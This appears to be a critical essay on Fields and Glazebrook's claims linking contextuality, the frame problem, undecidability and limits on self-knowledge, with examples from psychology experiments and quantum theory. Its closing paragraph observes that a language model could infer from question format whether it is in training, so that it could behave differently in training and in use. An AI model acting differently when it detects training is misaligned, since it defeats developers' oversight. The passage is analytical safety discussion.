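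The same question of definition applies to Theorem 7.1. In 2023 Fields and Glazebrook explained that two non-commuting reference frames act on the same system, so using one makes the outcome of the other unpredictable. That describes direct influence, which researchers using Contextuality-by-Default set aside before they look for contextuality. Fields and Glazebrook say the 2020 proof uses methods from Dzhafarov and colleagues, so the original theorem may account for direct influence, but the later summaries do not show how.

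Opinion polls can show order effects without contextuality. Wang and Busemeyer collected a large set of polls in which pairs of questions appeared in both orders. Basieva and colleagues report that the order affected people's answers, but that an analysis with Contextuality-by-Default found no contextuality in any pair.

### Experiments on human choices

For several years, every search for contextuality in human behaviour failed to find it. *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?* (2015) reviews data on opinion polls, visual illusions, word combinations and other tasks, and finds no evidence of it. *Testing Contextuality in Cyclic Psychophysical Systems of High Ranks* (2016) extends the search to perceptual experiments with cycles of six and eight contexts, and also finds no evidence. The researchers began to suspect that human behaviour is never contextual in this sense.

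Direct influence had misled researchers in some earlier studies. In a 2013 experiment by Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo, people chose an animal and a matching sound. They chose the tiger over the cat 86% of the time when the sounds on offer were growls and whinnies, but only 23% of the time when the sounds were snorts and meows. This shift alone adds 1.26 to D. The usual test from physics leaves D out, so it is unreliable here.

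Cervantes and Dzhafarov looked for a task that would make S as large as possible. They used four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Gerda and the Snow Queen are beautiful, while the Troll and the Old Finn Woman are unattractive. Gerda and the Old Finn Woman are kind, and the other two are evil. Each person was offered two characters, either Gerda and the Troll or the Snow Queen and the Old Finn Woman, and two traits, either beautiful and unattractive or kind and evil. They had to pick one character and one trait that matched the story. The two pairs of characters and two pairs of traits give four contexts, and each person saw only one.

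If everyone follows the story, S reaches its maximum of 4. The choices "Gerda", "Snow Queen", "beautiful" and "kind" each score +1, and their alternatives score −1. In three contexts the two scores always match, because Gerda is beautiful and kind and the Snow Queen is beautiful. In the fourth they are always opposite, because the Snow Queen is evil and the Old Finn Woman is kind.

In January 2017, 1,799 people completed the task online, about 450 in each context. Just over 8% gave answers that did not fit the story. With those answers included, the published counts give an S of about 3.35, so the result is contextual if D is below about 1.35. Cervantes and Dzhafarov found that the two choices influenced each other directly, but not enough to account for the result, and they report strong contextuality.

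Basieva and colleagues then ran six more online experiments of similar design, four with cycles of three questions and two with cycles of four. They also found contextuality in these.

These results reveal less about the mind than the word "contextuality" might suggest. People in the Snow Queen experiment were told which combinations were correct and saw both choices on one screen, so they could coordinate their answers by ordinary reasoning, just as the people in the imaginary survey could toss a coin and then give opposite answers. Basieva and colleagues stress that ordinary psychological models are compatible with contextual results. Signed probabilities would not fit these data without further changes, because direct influence breaks the no-signalling condition they require.

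Researchers have also looked beyond human choices. *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* applies the sheaf approach to sentences that initially mislead readers. In biology, Fields and colleagues treat the adjustable thresholds in many cell-signalling systems as cases of ordinary direct influence. They cite one possible exception, the interference between glucose and lactose in the bacterium *E. coli*.

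None of the experiments on human choice tests the Fields–Glazebrook formalism. The psychologists identify contextuality from the observed frequencies alone, without needing a diagram. Researchers could test the formalism by using it to predict, before collecting any answers, which sets of questions will be contextual.

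## What do they say a finite mind or machine cannot know about context?

Fields and Glazebrook end their 2020 paper by relating contextuality to the frame problem, which they describe as another limit on what a finite agent can observe and infer. In related work, Fields and several co-authors argue that no finite system can be certain where the effects of its actions end, and that no system can fully represent itself.

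### A robot and a lamp

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, in a formal language, that a plan would achieve its goal. Suppose a household robot has to switch on a lamp and then fetch a letter from the desk. It has an axiom that pressing the switch turns on the lamp. To prove that the plan will work, the robot also needs to prove that the letter will still be on the desk after it presses the switch, and the axiom does not imply this. Its programmers could write a statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 50 actions and 1,000 facts could require almost 50,000 statements.

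A shorter method is to have the robot assume that a fact persists unless an axiom implies it changes. Logicians had to refine this rule to handle simultaneous actions and indirect effects, such as a lamp that moves because the robot moved the table under it. They succeeded well enough that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

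The rule works only if the axioms cover every change that matters. If the lamp shares a fuse with the freezer, pressing the switch could spoil the food. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate when the robot acts. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, treats the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. Wheeler also discusses Hubert Dreyfus's rival diagnosis, which traces the problem partly to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

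A process is informationally unencapsulated if there is no advance limit on what information could be relevant to it. The robot's emergency stop is encapsulated, because it responds to any obstacle within ten centimetres whatever else the robot believes. Deciding whether to press the switch is unencapsulated, because facts about the freezer, a sleeping child or the price of electricity might matter. In a note to the 2020 paper, Fields and Glazebrook compare this difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

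### Contextuality and open environments

In 2023 Fields and Glazebrook restated Corollary 8.1 of the earlier paper, that a system of linked classifiers can be informationally unencapsulated only if there is no intrinsic contextuality. They equate being unencapsulated with solving the frame problem for an open environment, where nobody can list the relevant objects and properties in advance.

The corollary is plausible because a system that freely uses all its information seems to need one model that covers every question at once. No single joint distribution can fit contextual data, such as the survey about chocolate, pain and dentists.

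But the system can still predict such data if its predictions depend on the context. Contextuality is an obstacle only if the system cannot tell which context it is in or does not know which contexts are possible. That is often true in an open environment, but then the missing knowledge causes trouble whether or not the data are contextual. For example, a robot that does not know about the fuse faces the frame problem even if ordinary probabilities describe its world.

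Fields and Glazebrook also reason in the opposite direction, suggesting that contextuality must be common because the frame problem exists. If agents could reliably identify the part of the world that matters to a task, they argue, the problem would not arise. Corollary 8.1 does not support this inference. Under the corollary, the frame problem can be solved only if contextuality is absent, but it may go unsolved for other reasons, such as too little memory or a hidden fuse.

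People manage, in Fields and Glazebrook's view, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but can fail without warning. In the 2020 paper they suggest that these heuristics emerge from competition within the global neuronal workspace. Shanahan and Baars, in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*, had proposed such an architecture as an answer to Fodor. Many processes run in parallel, so no central process has to sift the relevant information from the irrelevant. Researchers at Anthropic have since reported a global workspace in language models, a claim that prompted a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

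### Is the frame problem as hard as the halting problem?

In *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, Dietrich and Fields (2020) argue for the stronger claim that the frame problem in an open environment is equivalent to the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

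Dietrich and Fields begin with a finite agent in a larger environment. The agent can use only part of its capacity as memory, so it can represent only part of the environment, but its next observation may depend on the rest. To choose its behaviour reliably, the agent has to predict its own next state, which depends on that observation. They generously assume that the agent has a complete copy of its own program.

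They then argue that the frame problem and the halting problem are equivalent. If the agent cannot predict the environment's next state, it does not know the full program and input that govern the agent and environment together, so it cannot build a device that decides whether that program halts. Conversely, if nobody can solve the halting problem, the agent cannot deduce whether it will halt at the next step. It then cannot predict its own next state, so the frame problem is unsolvable too.

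Neither argument works as it stands. The halting problem takes the program and its input as given, so not knowing them is a different difficulty. The problem is hard because there is no limit on how long a program may run, but you can find out whether a known program stops at its next step by running that step. Finite memory makes the question easier still. A machine with ten bits of memory and no new input has 1,024 possible states, so if it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop.

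*Rice's theorem and the halting problem*, a LessWrong post, gives a different, standard proof of this kind. It describes a machine that runs a chosen program and, if that program stops, then computes something else. Anyone who could always tell what the machine computes could also tell whether the program stops.

The same method works for the robot. Suppose the switch starts a computer that runs an arbitrary program and turns off the freezer when the program finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether pressing the switch will ever affect the freezer would solve the halting problem. This proves a version of Dietrich and Fields's conclusion, but only for environments with unlimited memory and for effects at any time in the future. If the robot needs to know only whether the freezer will turn off this week, the answer is computable, because the computer can take only a finite number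 of steps in a week.

Dietrich and Fields also appeal to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether a program computes a given function. They conclude that nobody can decide, for every program, whether it solves the frame problem. But a solution could exist even if no general method can recognise every solution. For example, no program can recognise every correct sorting program, yet programmers write sorting programs and prove that they work.

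An agent can therefore be very competent even though the frame problem is undecidable in general. Dietrich and Fields point out that an agent in a closed domain, with a finite list of objects and properties, can solve the problem by checking every item. AI agents that edit software can run tests after each change, and they already complete jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. A theorem about the worst case can't be used to calculate how often they fail at ordinary work.

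Dietrich and Fields cite climate change, antibiotic resistance and the Covid-19 pandemic as failures to anticipate side effects. These examples show how harmful such failures can be, but ordinary ignorance and conflicting interests could explain them without appeal to undecidability.

### Do separate observers always find contextuality?

The 2023 paper extends the argument to quantum theory. Alice is an agent, and Bob is everything else she interacts with. The boundary between them is made of quantum bits, or qubits, and measuring each qubit gives one of two results. Alice reads part of the boundary with a quantum reference frame, which here includes a physical standard and the qubits she applies it to. A thermometer similarly combines a scale with a point of contact with the air.

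Two systems are separable if each has a complete quantum state of its own. If they are entangled, the pair has a complete state but its members do not. For example, physicists can prepare two particles whose spins are always opposite when measured along the same axis, although neither particle has a definite spin by itself.

According to Lemma 2.1, if Alice has two separable parts, each with its own reference frame, the frames do not commute. Fields and Glazebrook argue that if the frames did commute, their two cone-cocone diagrams would merge into one with a common core. The parts would then carry out a single process together, which would leave them entangled. In Theorem 2.1, they combine this lemma with Theorem 7.1 of the 2020 paper to conclude that the results obtained with the two frames will exhibit contextuality.

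In ordinary quantum mechanics, though, operations on separate systems always commute. If X acts on one system, Y acts on another, and I leaves a system unchanged, then

(X ⊗ I)(I ⊗ Y) = (I ⊗ Y)(X ⊗ I) = X ⊗ Y.

This holds whether or not the systems are entangled. It also holds for the boundary in the 2023 paper, where each basic measurement acts on one qubit and Alice's two frames read different qubits.

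In Lemma 2.1, then, "commute" must mean something other than its usual sense. The proof suggests that two frames commute when one core can serve both. That definition is not enough to prove the lemma, because the combined operation X ⊗ Y acts on both systems but leaves them separable if they were separable before. The lemma holds only if sharing a core requires a process that entangles Alice's parts. With that requirement, the lemma follows almost directly from the definition, but Fields and Glazebrook can no longer assume that a result about measurements that fail to commute in the usual sense will apply.

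Their best reply is that measurements on separate particles commute at a single moment, but measurements at different moments may not if the particles interact in between. One of Alice's frames may disturb Bob in a way that later affects the qubits her other frame reads. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) adds that a limited energy supply can force a system to use its frames one after another. *Control flow in active inference systems* (Fields, Fabrocini and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *E. coli*, which turns on the machinery for digesting a particular sugar only when it detects that sugar.

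This reply gives a reason to expect order effects in living things, but it does not prove the lemma. Whether a disturbance spreads depends on interactions inside Bob, so the separability of Alice's parts cannot guarantee that it will. Order effects can also occur without contextuality, as they did in the opinion polls.

### Can an agent tell what its action has changed?

The quantum frame problem is to determine whether an action changes the entanglement entropy of the environment, which measures how strongly two parts of a system are entangled. For two qubits, it ranges from zero, when they are separable, to one bit. Fields and Glazebrook divide the environment in two in whichever way gives the largest value. They say models of local causes may be good enough in practice if an action leaves this value unchanged, but are insufficient if the value changes.

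Fields and Glazebrook state in Theorem 3.1 that the quantum frame problem is algorithmically undecidable. Their proof starts from the claim that a single reference frame cannot measure the environment's entanglement entropy. A set of commuting frames counts as a single frame, so Alice needs separable parts whose frames do not commute. But each part has only one effective frame, so no part can measure the entropy alone, and neither can any further part that tries to combine the results. Alice therefore cannot tell whether the entropy has changed.

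This argument shows at most that Alice lacks the necessary data. A problem is undecidable in Turing's sense if no algorithm gives the right answer for every possible input, even though each input states the case completely. An algorithm given a complete description of a finite environment and a fixed list of its parts could solve the quantum frame problem.

Suppose an environment consists of two qubits, both set to 0. An action puts the first qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then flips the second whenever the first is 1. The qubits are now fully entangled, and their entanglement entropy has risen from zero to one bit. A computer can estimate the change for larger systems in the same way, though the amount of computation required grows quickly with the size of the system.

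The weaker claim that an observer cannot find out the entropy has better support. Dietrich and Fields (2020) point out that interaction gives an agent only a finite string of bits, which does not determine the size or structure of what lies beyond the boundary. They relate this to Edward Moore's proof that no finite series of experiments can reveal the full workings of a sealed machine. A box that has displayed 0 a thousand times may contain a counter that makes it display 1 next. Physicists can estimate entanglement in a laboratory by preparing the same state many times, but an agent cannot prepare many copies of its whole environment.

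Fields and Glazebrook conclude in Corollary 3.2 that no finite system can determine that all the effects of its actions stay within one part of the environment. They derive this from Theorem 3.1, arguing that the system would first have to establish that this part is not entangled with the rest. But entanglement is a poor guide to where effects spread. A falling vase can dent the floor without being entangled with it, and acting on one of two entangled particles does not change the statistics of the other.

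The sealed box gives a better reason to accept the corollary. The robot cannot rule out a connection that has had no visible effect so far, however often it tests the lamp. Guénin-Carlut (2026) makes a similar point in *A Tale of Two Principles* with a pendulum, which obeys a simple law of motion until friction wears through its string.

### Bell experiments

In a Bell experiment, two observers each measure one particle of an entangled pair. With suitable detector settings, the results are contextual, like those of the envelope game. Fields and Glazebrook accept these results but argue that treating them as measurements of entanglement requires hidden assumptions.

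The observers have to compare their results by exchanging physical signals. To read these signals, both observers need a common standard, such as an agreed vertical axis. According to Fields and Glazebrook, sharing this standard entangles the observers, but the experiment requires them to be separate and to choose their measurements freely. Physicists therefore have to assume that outside influences fix the observers' choice of code and leave everything else alone, including their choice of measurements. Fields and Glazebrook call this fine-tuning.

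They support this with Eric Cavalcanti's result that any classical causal model that violates a Bell inequality requires fine-tuning. That result is about classical explanations of the correlations, and it does not imply that observers who exchange messages need fine-tuning. Two gyroscopes that both point upwards share an axis, although each can have its own complete state. Observers can similarly agree on a code before the experiment starts.

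If sharing a standard did require entanglement, the same problem would arise for two people who toss coins in separate rooms and report the results by telephone. According to Theorem 2.1, their results should also be contextual if the two people count as separable parts of one observer with different frames. Yet the results have a joint distribution, which gives each pair a probability of 1/4.

Fields and Glazebrook are more persuasive about hidden assumptions in other settings. An observer has to draw energy from its surroundings to record data, and its measuring parts cannot track every effect of that exchange. For example, a robot that measures the temperature of a room also warms it. A finite causal model also leaves out any influence its author did not include. Both cases give good reason to check a model's assumptions, but ordinary direct influence is enough to explain them.

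Other researchers have criticised the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Guénin-Carlut reviews their objections, including Kathryn Nave's argument that the principle fails to account for the thermodynamic processes by which living things build their own organisation. That objection is not about the proofs in the 2023 paper. Guénin-Carlut defends a version of the principle based on Fields's work, but uses "contextuality" to mean the way an agent's engagement with the world helps create the quantities it observes. This is broader than the absence of a joint distribution, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

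### Can a system know itself?

In the 2024 paper, Fields and colleagues apply similar reasoning to self-knowledge. According to their Theorem 1, no system can use one of its reference frames to determine the size or complete input-output behaviour of any frame, whether that same frame, another of its own, or another system's. They argue that a frame that reads m bits takes many more than m bits to build, so it cannot read enough bits to count its own parts. For a simple decision tree, they say, the number of bits needed grows as m² log₂ m, so doubling m from 8 to 16 multiplies it by more than five.

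Fields and Glazebrook therefore argue that no component of a system can completely control another or identify the changes of context that alter its behaviour. A supervisory layer has the same limits, so adding one cannot make the system's model of itself complete. They see a related limit on meta-learning, in which a higher-level process improves the way lower-level processes learn. The feedback that trains the higher level has to come through lower-level components. Using meta-learning to explain how those components provide the feedback would lead to an infinite regress, so Fields and Glazebrook conclude that any such system will fall somewhat short of optimal.

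Fields and colleagues compare these limits with work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people explaining their own behaviour relied on shared theories about its causes and often missed the actual causes. Fields and colleagues expect neural networks to invent explanations of themselves in the same way.

The theorem still allows a system to know a good deal about itself. A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code, and many short programs print their own code exactly. Fields and colleagues answer that, by Rice's theorem, even a system with its full code cannot generally determine what it will do on every input. But a useful explanation rarely requires that much. To explain why it rejected a loan application, a bank's program only has to identify what decided that one case.

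Fields and colleagues also claim that no neural network can represent to itself whether it is in training. In their model, a control bit switches the network between processing inputs and updating its weights. They argue that sending the network this bit would have no effect, because its value never changes within either mode. Yet a bit that is 1 during training and 0 afterwards does distinguish the two modes. Common machine-learning software already passes such a flag to dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a network during training but normally leave them on in use. A language model could also infer that it is in training if the training questions have a recognisable format. Developers who need a model to behave the same way in training and in use therefore cannot rely on this theorem to guarantee that the model can't tell the two apart.
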